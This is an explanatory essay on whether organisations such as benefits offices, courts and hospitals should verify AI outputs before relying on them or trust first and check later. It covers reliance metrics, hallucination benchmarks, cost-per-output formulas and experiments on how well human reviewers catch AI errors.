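# Verifying AI outputs before relying on them, or trusting first and checking later, in high-stakes organisations

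## What trust, reliance and verification mean

Hospitals, courts, law firms and government agencies act on text, scores and recommendations that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce. Some of these outputs are wrong, so an organisation that uses them needs a policy on checking. Verification before reliance, or verify-then-trust, means that nobody acts on an output, or on a system's outputs in general, until a defined check has succeeded. Trust but verify means that staff act on outputs by default and check them afterwards, by sample or when something looks wrong. People who disagree about the two policies mostly disagree about how many errors the available checks catch, how much time and money they take, and who is harmed by the errors they miss.

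Suppose a government benefits office uses an AI system to draft 10,000 decision letters a year. A caseworker gives the system a claimant's file, and it returns a letter stating the decision, the weekly amount, the rule applied and the appeal deadline. The office posts the letter under its own name. Each percentage point in the error rate means 100 wrong letters a year, and one wrong letter can leave a household unable to pay its rent.

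That last fact makes the office high-stakes. Equally important, the office is public-facing, meaning that the people harmed by an error did not choose the AI system, may not know that it exists, and usually cannot check its work. A claimant has the letter but not the rulebook or the caseworker's training. Patients and defendants are in much the same position. A scientist who asks a chatbot for a few lines of plotting code is better off, because they chose the tool and can run the code and look at the plot. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, argues that the work of evaluating these tools falls on those least able to do it, including people who go to court without a lawyer. Those litigants often chose the tool themselves but have no way to tell whether it is right.

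### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, although the two are nearly the same in ordinary speech. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as a pilot leaving the autopilot on or a caseworker sending a letter that a system produced. Drawing on the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, Lee and See propose that beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. *Trust Us*, a later attempt to reconcile rival definitions, adds that people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive before they form the intention.

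Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A caseworker with forty letters to send by five o'clock may distrust the drafting system and still send its letters. "Trust but verify" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since staff can follow the policy fully without any confidence in the system.

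A staff survey on trust is weak evidence about how well an organisation handles AI errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, and they argue that trust scores do not show whether people relied on the advice when they should have. People's confidence in their own checking may be no better a guide. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from researchers who write code, each describing how the researcher judged the AI's work on one task. Just over half reported running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable link to the checks they reported, but it did correlate with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.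 These are recollections of single tasks, and people may check more than they write down, but an organisation that asks staff whether they are sure of an AI output should expect their answers to be a similarly poor guide to what they checked.

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance differently. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she identified trust between people by its dependence on another person's good will. Merely relying on people means depending on their habits, their fears or some other motive that needs no good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". For example, shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the local shelves may have to go on buying there.

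By that standard, people can rely on an AI drafting system, as Kant's neighbours relied on his walk, but they cannot trust it unless software can bear people good will. Claimants can trust the benefits office, because it owes them some care and can let them down. Lee and See use "trust" more broadly, to include trust in automation. The two accounts are compatible enough in practice. Baier holds that reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other's good will. Without good will, the grounds for relying on a system have to come from its record and from checks on its work.

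### Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one, so less reliance is not always safer. Lee and See give an example of each error. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

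Counting how often people follow correct advice does not measure this properly. As *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, a person who agrees with a correct recommendation may have recognised its merit or may simply have reached the same answer alone. Many experiments therefore work in steps: the participant decides, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for such experiments in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out case by case:

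- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person held on to the right answer.

Suppose a caseworker makes a yes-or-no judgment on 100 claims before seeing the AI's recommendation, with these invented results:

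| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right at first | 70 | 10 |
| Caseworker wrong at first | 15 | 5 |

If the caseworker switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the 15 claims where the AI could have helped, RAIR is 12/15, or 80%. If the caseworker keeps their own answer on 4 of the 10 where the AI could have done damage, RSR is 4/10, or 40%. Assuming no changes where the two agreed, 86 of the final decisions are right. A colleague who copies the AI every time gets 85 right, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Accuracy alone would not show that this colleague catches none of the AI's errors.

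Both ratios exclude the 75 claims on which caseworker and AI agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, without an initial disagreement there is no clear sign of reliance. That is sensible for an experiment, but five of those 75 decisions were wrong, and the claimants still bear the consequences. One ratio can also change without the other. *Explain To Decide* reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own study, explanations of the AI's advice affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. The participants in most of this research are also unrepresentative, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

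A caseworker who opens a finished draft has made no first judgment, so neither ratio applies. Williams instead uses two simpler rates: how often reviewers accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output (the catch rate). If 200 of the 10,000 letters are wrong and reviewers stop 120 of them, the catch rate is 60% and 80 wrong letters go out.

### Errors of commission and omission

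How high a catch rate can go depends on the kind of error. An error of commission is present in the output: an invented court case in a legal brief, or a wrong income figure in a benefits letter. A reviewer can compare it with a source. An error of omission is something that should be there and is missing. The letter may be accurate in every sentence and fail to mention a disability supplement for which the claimant qualifies. (Psychologists who study automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice while discounting evidence against it, use the same two words for the operator's mistakes rather than the machine's.)

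Williams argues that nothing in an output shows what is missing, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. This is slightly too strong, because a checklist can reveal that a letter lacks a required appeal deadline without anyone reopening the file. The argument does hold for omissions that nobody could list in advance because they depend on the facts of the case, such as the forgotten supplement. To notice that omission, the caseworker has to check the claimant's file against the rules, and by then the system has saved very little time.

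### Output checks and system tests

The caseworker who compares a letter with the file is doing an output check, which examines a single output. A system test measures how often a system errs on a kind of task, either before an organisation adopts it or while it is in use. For example, the office could ask experienced staff to redo 300 letters from old files and count the differences. This would be far too slow for every letter, but it is practical for a sample, and it reveals omissions as well as false statements.

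Output checks and system tests cannot replace each other. An output check can stop a wrong letter, but finding no errors in one letter is hardly any evidence about the next. A system test gives an error rate, but a rate of 2% doesn't identify which 200 of the year's letters are wrong.

A test result also applies to the task tested and may not hold for others. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that tracks the abilities of particular functions rather than the system as a whole. Trust in AI systems needs to be highly specific in this sense. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged", excellent on some difficult tasks and poor on others that look simpler. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from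 a large set of long ones. The earlier experience feels relevant but may be no guide to how well the tool will do the new task. Models also change, sometimes without a new version name, so an old result can stop being valid without users noticing.

Williams goes further and argues that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document at all, because it is a particular piece of writing and not a draw from a fixed population. This is a fair concern for a one-off legal brief, but much less convincing for an office that sends thousands of letters of one type. It is also hard to reconcile with Williams' own call for failure rates by task.

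### How often current models guess

A benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis is directly relevant to whether the outputs of late-2026 models still need checking. The benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, covers factual knowledge in fields including law, health and business. When it was released, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm introduced version 1.1 in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. This version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

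Its best-known figure, the "hallucination rate", is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none, so it can be much higher than the share of all responses that are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the top scorer, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its responses were wrong, and the other 9% were partial answers or no answer. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

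The rate varies widely between models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy, which does not measure how often a model guesses. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium effort setting, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high, have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, although it is a very small model, so a model with limited knowledge can still have a low rate.

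These numbers can't be used to predict the error rate in benefits letters. The questions are deliberately hard and test what a model learned in training, whereas the office supplies the claimant's file and can supply the rules. The results do show that the strongest models still give false answers when they could have declined to answer. An office should probably choose a model that guesses less, but such a model may leave a paragraph out of a drafted letter, which is harder to notice than an unanswered quiz question.

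## How the two approaches differ, and when each costs less

Whichever model the benefits office chooses, some of its letters will be wrong, and the office has to decide whether to check them before or after posting them. "Verification before reliance" and "trust but verify" differ in this timing, and also in what happens by default, who has to produce evidence, and who bears the consequences of errors in the meantime.

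| | Verification before reliance | Trust but verify |
|---|---|---|
| What happens by default | The letter waits | The letter goes out |
| Who must produce evidence | Anyone who wants to send the letter must show that it passed the check | Anyone who doubts the letter must find the error |
| When the check comes | Before posting | After posting, for a sample or when someone complains |
| Who bears errors in the meantime | Nobody outside the office, although every claimant waits longer | Claimants, until someone notices |

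The default matters most when staff are busy. Under verification before reliance, if the reviewers fall ill for a week, unsent letters pile up and a manager notices. Under trust but verify, the letters go out as usual, so the policy can turn into unchecked use without anyone having chosen it. A ban on AI drafting differs from both because the office could not send an AI-drafted letter, however good the evidence for it.

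An office can combine the two approaches by verifying the drafting system before relying on it, but trusting the letters first and checking them later. It might test the system on old files before adopting it, then send new letters unread and audit a sample of them. In a staged release, the office moves gradually from the first approach towards the second, loosening the output checks as evidence accumulates.

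"Zero trust" in computer security concerns access to a network, so it is not a stricter form of checking AI outputs before relying on them. Under draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, a device's location is no reason to trust it, and the organisation authenticates both user and device before connecting them to anything. An AI drafting system with valid credentials could pass all these controls and still put the wrong weekly amount in a letter.

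Checking first need not express distrust either. For *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and found a correlation of 0.01 between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how readily they double-checked before acting. Two-thirds said they double-checked, while only 16% said they did not generally trust the answers. The survey had only one question on trust and one on checking, it could not rule out a weak link, and people may check less than they report. Still, its results don't support the idea that people who trust a system will stop checking it.

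What counts as a check is more disputed. In the opinion piece *Don't Trust. Verify*, Rochia (2026), a former compliance officer, distinguishes review, which means judging whether an output looks acceptable, from verification, which means examining the inputs, assumptions and reasoning behind it. Rochia argues that reviewers under time pressure mostly judge plausibility, and that fluent text is plausible even when it is wrong. This is a good reason not to count a quick read as a check. But Rochia's standard is stricter than a benefits letter needs, because a caseworker can recalculate the weekly amount from the file and the rules without knowing how the model arrived at its figure.

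### From a Russian proverb to AI policy

"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb that rhymes in the original (*doveryai, no proveryai*). A version of it became a Soviet slogan in 1938 when, after months of indiscriminate persecution, the Communist Party newspaper *Pravda* told officials to trust party members and check on them at the same time. The writer Suzanne Massie taught the proverb to US President Ronald Reagan in the 1980s. Reagan quoted it at the signing of the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied that Reagan repeated it at every meeting (Reagan, 1987, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

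The treaty required much less trust than the proverb suggests. American negotiators presented an inspection protocol along with their draft treaty three months before the signing, according to Reagan's *Statement on the Proposed Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). Around the time of the summit, Reagan repeatedly said he was wary of signing anything without sufficient provisions for verification, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Washington Summit*. The final text let each side's inspection teams live on the other's territory. Each government therefore had to give the other evidence of compliance, and neither signed until they had agreed how to collect it. An office that sends its letters and audits a few of them later is following a much weaker policy than the one Reagan's phrase described.

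In AI policy, "trust but verify" has mostly been applied to developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, bases its principles for governing the most capable AI models on this idea. It uses the phrase to mean recognising what developers know about their own technology while making sure that outsiders can validate their claims. One of its historical examples is ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. The report also cites a 2024 index on which the major AI developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks. It recommends public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release.

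These measures would help the benefits office choose a model, but a caseworker can't use them to check whether a particular letter is right. Even if all of a developer's safety claims are true, its model could still misread a claimant's income.

The legal profession has a newer phrase, "do not trust until verified". Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), based on 17 interviews with judges, lawyers and technology specialists, attributes it to Maura Grossman, a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo. Grossman was describing how norms changed after *Shahid v. Esaam*, a 2025 Georgia case in which a judge relied on a draft by one party's lawyer and issued an order containing citations invented by an AI system. Thomson Reuters' *From 'trust but verify' to 'do not trust until verified'*, a blog post that also advertises the company's legal AI product,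 presents the change as one that experts see across the profession.

The case is weaker evidence for the new phrase than it first appears. The judge never checked the citations, and "trust but verify" would also have called for a check at some point, although a later check would have come after the order had taken effect. Lawyers' formal duties are also less absolute than the slogan. Williams reports that the documents imposing them refer to verification and reliance rather than trust, and the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. Thomson Reuters itself considers it unrealistic to expect people to verify every AI-generated citation and factual statement by hand at scale.

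### The cost per output

If nobody can check everything thoroughly, an office needs some way of telling when a check is worth its cost. For the benefits office, seven quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- p, the error rate
- L, the harm that one wrong letter does
- q, the catch rate
- c, the cost of checking one letter
- D, the cost of holding one letter back for a check
- r, the share of the harm that a later correction can still reverse
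- f, the share of letters that staff check afterwards

With no check, the expected cost of a letter is pL. A check before posting removes a share q of that cost but adds c and D to every letter, correct or not. A check after posting adds no delay, but it covers only a share f of letters, detects a share q of the errors in them, and reverses only a share r of the harm from the errors it detects.

In an example with invented figures, a wrong letter does $2,000 of harm, a 15-minute check costs $15, and the delay costs $2. Reviewers catch 60% of wrong letters, and a later correction reverses half the harm. An office would have to measure the catch rate in particular.

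| Policy | Cost per letter | If 2% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | pL | $40.00 | $20.00 |
| Check every letter before posting | pL(1 − q) + c + D | $33.00 | $25.00 |
| Check every letter afterwards (f = 1) | pL(1 − fqr) + fc | $43.00 | $29.00 |
| Check a 10% sample afterwards (f = 0.1) | pL(1 − fqr) + fc | $40.30 | $20.90 |

At an error rate of 2%, checking first is the cheapest policy. The 80 wrong letters that reviewers miss each year do $160,000 of harm, and checking and delay add $170,000. The total is $330,000, compared with $400,000 for sending everything unchecked. At an error rate of 1%, sending everything unchecked costs less, because the office would pay the same $170,000 to stop 60 wrong letters instead of 120.

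Checking every letter before posting costs less than not checking when pLq is greater than c + D, which here means an error rate above 17/1,200, or about 1.4%. Checking every letter after posting costs less than not checking only when pLqr is greater than c, which here means an error rate above 2.5%, and at those rates checking first is cheaper still. With these figures, a full check after posting is therefore never the cheapest choice. It could become the cheapest if holding a letter back cost more than c(1 − r)/r, which is $15 here. Trusting first and checking later therefore suits work in which waiting is expensive and mistakes are easy to undo.

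Factories have long used a simpler version of this comparison. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains an all-or-none rule for parts from suppliers, proposed by the American quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming. The rule compares the share of parts that are defective with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective one. If the share is higher, the factory inspects every part, and if it is lower, the factory inspects none. In one example, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a defective circuit cost $30 to repair, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so testing them all wasted nearly $18 per television.

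The letters follow a similar all-or-none pattern because the cost of later checks changes linearly with f. If the only aim is to correct letters, it is always cheapest to check either none or all of them. Deming opposed routine sampling of shipments for much the same reason. According to Baudin (2017), Deming called it a waste of money that guaranteed defective products for some customers.

Deming's rule depends on conditions that the benefits office can't meet. The rule assumes that inspection finds every defective part and that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, so a bad circuit costs the company a repair. Nobody tests a letter after the office posts it. With a perfect check and no delay, the office's break-even error rate would be 15/2,000, or 0.75%. The delay and a reviewer who misses 40% of the errors almost double that rate. On this formula, poor checking is therefore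 a reason to check less, though it is also a reason to improve the check or the system.

A single error rate for all letters is crude, since a routine renewal is safer than a disputed disability claim. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a rule for using a quick, fallible check that scores each output. Under this rule, an organisation accepts outputs with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and pays for a thorough check on the rest. Suppose the score is the probability that a letter is right, a thorough check costs $17 including delay and never fails, and throwing away a good draft wastes $60 of a caseworker's time. The office should then post a letter without a thorough check only if its score is above 1 − 17/2,000, or about 99%, and discard it without one only if its score is below 17/60, or about 28%. The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so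 that 99 of every 100 letters with a score of 99% are right.

### What a small sample is for

On the figures above, the 10% sample looks like a waste of money. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers spend $15,000 reading 1,000 letters and save $12,000 by finding 12 of the 20 wrong ones. At 1%, they save only $6,000.

The best policy depends on the error rate, which the office does not know in advance. Compared with no checking, checking first saves $70,000 a year if the rate is 2% but loses $50,000 if it is 1%. The office can estimate the rate cheaply by checking a sample, at a net cost of $3,000 to $9,000. Deming's rule also allowed for this, as SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable.

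Because the reviewers miss 40% of errors, finding 12 in 1,000 letters indicates a true rate of about 2%, not 1.2%. The count also varies by chance. If the office starts checking every letter whenever it finds nine or more errors in the sample, it will choose the wrong policy about 15% of the time, whether the true rate is 1% or 2%. Taking a larger sample, or having experienced staff redo a smaller number of letters from the files, would reduce this risk.

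The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) uses the method on a national scale, without AI. FOX 5 NY's *USDA*, a news report, describes how the states together review about 50,000 household files a year and the US Department of Agriculture then reviews about half of them again. USDA (2026) used such reviews to put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, above the 6% threshold set by Congress. The reviews are useful because they show which states make the most errors, whereas correcting 50,000 files does little for a national programme.

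Checking a sample is also a waste if the office would post its letters unchecked whatever the sample showed. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old result in decision theory, that information has value only if it could change what someone does.

### Emergencies, irreversible decisions and shared records

In emergency triage, the harm from delay, D, can be larger than everything else. Suppose an AI system ranks patients as they arrive at a hospital, with the same error rate and catch rate as the letters. Checking every ranking before anyone acts on it helps 12 patients in 1,000 but delays all 1,000. Ignoring the staff cost, the check is worthwhile only if the average harm per patient from the delay is less than 1.2% of the harm from a wrong ranking. Checking afterwards is little better, because an hour later the harm may be irreversible.

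*The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" Protocol*, from United Nations University, recommends that people actively verify AI outputs "where speed is not critical", but this doesn't cover emergency rooms, where speed is often critical. One option is for the hospital to test the system thoroughly before it ranks any patients, since this doesn't delay patients when they arrive. Staff could also, by default, act at once when the system ranks a patient as urgent, because a mistake there mostly wastes some staff time, and check before acting on a ranking that would make a patient wait.

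An irreversible denial is the opposite case. Suppose a wrong letter ends a family's housing support and they lose their home. The office can pay the arrears later but can't restore the tenancy, so r is close to zero. At an error rate of 2%, checking every letter afterwards would cost $55 a letter, $15 more than not checking, and would repair almost none of the harm.

Wang and colleagues add a third option, declining to act. They study AI agents that act on stored information, such as a shipping address saved two months ago. The address may be good enough for routine documents, but the agent should confirm it again before sending a valuable parcel. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best choice moves from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check as the harm from a mistake grows.

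Suppose an office uses AI to draft denial letters, and 2% of the denials are wrong. Checking a letter costs $17 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time. If the check flags a letter, a caseworker decides the case from scratch for $60. The check flags 11.6% of letters, which adds about $7 per letter for caseworkers' time, and 0.2% of all letters are wrong but still pass. Checking first therefore costs about $24 per letter plus 0.2% of the harm from a wrong denial. Sending letters unchecked is cheapest if that harm is below about $1,330, and checking first is cheapest from there up to about $18,000. Above that, giving every case straight to a caseworker is cheapest, because even a letter that passes the check is too risky.

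That last step assumes that caseworkers make no mistakes. A denial that has passed the check is still wrong about 0.23% of the time, so if caseworkers wrongly deny more claims than that, giving them every file is never the cheapest choice. SNAP's error rate measures payments rather than denials, but it suggests that error rates this low are rare.

The third option also leaves some work undone. In a simulated environment, Wang and colleagues compared their method with a fixed policy that had the same information. Their method spent 33.9% less on checks and allowed slightly more actions to proceed (44% against 39%), but more than half of the proposed actions still did not go ahead.

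Software architects seem to reason in a similar way. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and academics, who agreed that oversight should depend on how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change. One participant was willing to accept work without fully understanding it if the "blast radius", the damage an error could do, was limited. These are self-reports from one group of conference attendees, and they don't show that the attendees judge the potential damage well.

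It is especially hard to judge how far an error will spread when an output goes into a shared record. *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, an article by Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes an AI-generated case summary that someone accepts under pressure and files. The next reviewer tends to start from the summary instead of the original interview or call. The summary can mislead without containing a false statement, for example by turning a witness's hesitation into confident administrative language.

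Suppose five decisions will depend on a mistaken summary, which does $400 of harm each time. L is then $2,000, with only a fifth of it coming from the first decision. An audit after three decisions can prevent at most two-fifths of the harm, so r falls each time someone uses the record. The catch rate also falls. A caseworker who compares a later letter with the file will find that they agree, because the file now contains the mistake. Both effects favour checking a summary before filing it, even when its first use is trivial.

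Hopkins also points out that staff often fix a draft without recording the correction. The organisation then can't distinguish a reliable system from an unreliable one that careful employees keep repairing, and its estimate of p will be too low. Hopkins recommends keeping the source and linking key statements to it, which makes later checks possible. Hopkins also recommends keeping the AI's original draft and recording substantive corrections, which gives the organisation a better estimate of its error rate with little extra work. Hopkins offers no measurements of how often filed summaries mislead, but cites two older scandals that did not involve generative AI, the British Post Office's Horizon system and Australia's Robodebt programme, in which people had to disprove accounts produced by a computer system.

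### Costs outside the formula

Some omissions are easy to repair. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the cost of redoing work after a check finds an error. If rewriting a letter takes an hour and costs $60, this adds only 72 cents per letter to the cost of checking first at an error rate of 2%. In the paper's model, the user also chooses how deeply to check. Deeper checks, such as recalculating the result or consulting an expert, cost more than a quick look for obvious errors, so the catch rate depends partly on how much the office is willing to pay.

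The formula also treats each error as separate. If a software update makes the system apply last year's rates to every pensioner, hundreds of letters will be wrong in the same way, and finding one can lead the office to the rest. Checking a small sample is therefore more useful against such errors than the table shows, provided the office looks for the cause instead of just correcting the one letter.

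Who bears the harm makes the largest difference. The formula adds up everyone's costs as if one person paid them all, but the office pays for the checks, while claimants bear the delay and most of the harm from wrong letters. An office that counted only its own expenses might put a wrong letter at $200, the cost of handling the appeal, and ignore the delay. It would then post letters unchecked unless the error rate exceeded 15/120, or 12.5%.

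## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The calculations for the benefits office assumed that reviewers catch 60% of wrong letters. In experiments, the catch rate ranges from under 20% to over 80%, depending on the kind of error and who is looking for it.

The experiment most like checking a letter against a file is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). It showed 2,784 online workers ten tables each from company reports. Beside each table was a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, presented as extracted by an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the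 instructions, although the definitions appeared on every screen.

A benefits letter can go wrong in the same ways. A reviewer would probably notice a mistyped weekly amount but could easily miss that the system had applied the wrong rule. Caseworkers may do better than these workers because they know benefit rules better than these workers knew carbon accounting. But trained professionals can also miss errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, by the physician Sam Ashoo (2026), describes a study of junior clinicians who read medical information generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They detected 15.8% of its hallucinations (plausible but false statements), and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection was no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

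The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the emissions experiment as evidence of automation bias, because workers corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort was small. Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI beforehand, sceptics caught more errors, but the experiment can't show that making people more sceptical would have the same effect.

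### How wrong advice changes right answers

A reviewer who misses an error may not know the answer, so the miss is evidence of automation bias only if the reviewer would have been right without the advice. Researchers first described the bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, details a well-known medical example, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

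| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls combine the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm better, because its nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked harmless anatomy as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience helps, but the mammography results suggest that it doesn't always give full protection.

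Doctors are also vulnerable to wrong advice from large language models such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed up to six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according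 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

This trial had no group without AI, so it too can't separate the harm from bad advice from the loss of good advice. Other experiments suggest that bad advice can be worse than none. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones produced no significant gain over none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations also lowered accuracy below its unaided level, although correct ones raised it a great deal.

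People may not notice whether AI advice has made them more or less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, accuracy improved for 65 students after they used AI and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. A reviewer's feeling that the AI was useful is therefore poor evidence that it was right.

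Some people reject correct AI advice more often than they accept incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports this pattern among both the general public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in an identification task. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. The cadets' training and experience may have helped them resist bad advice without making them more willing to take good advice.

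### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

When an AI system cites its sources, a reviewer can check its answer against them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, CORA, with 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer to each, with passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up elsewhere.

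Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The average doesn't show the large difference between cases in which the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer and cases in which they thought none did. The two rows below correspond to RAIR and RSR, the measures of appropriate reliance introduced earlier.

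| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians reasonably gave weight to citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. When a wrong answer came with such a passage, they usually gave up their own correct answer.

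The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53% for the 35% figure and from 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. Its cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then seen support for it in the text. Chanda and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies answer correctness and citation quality separately.

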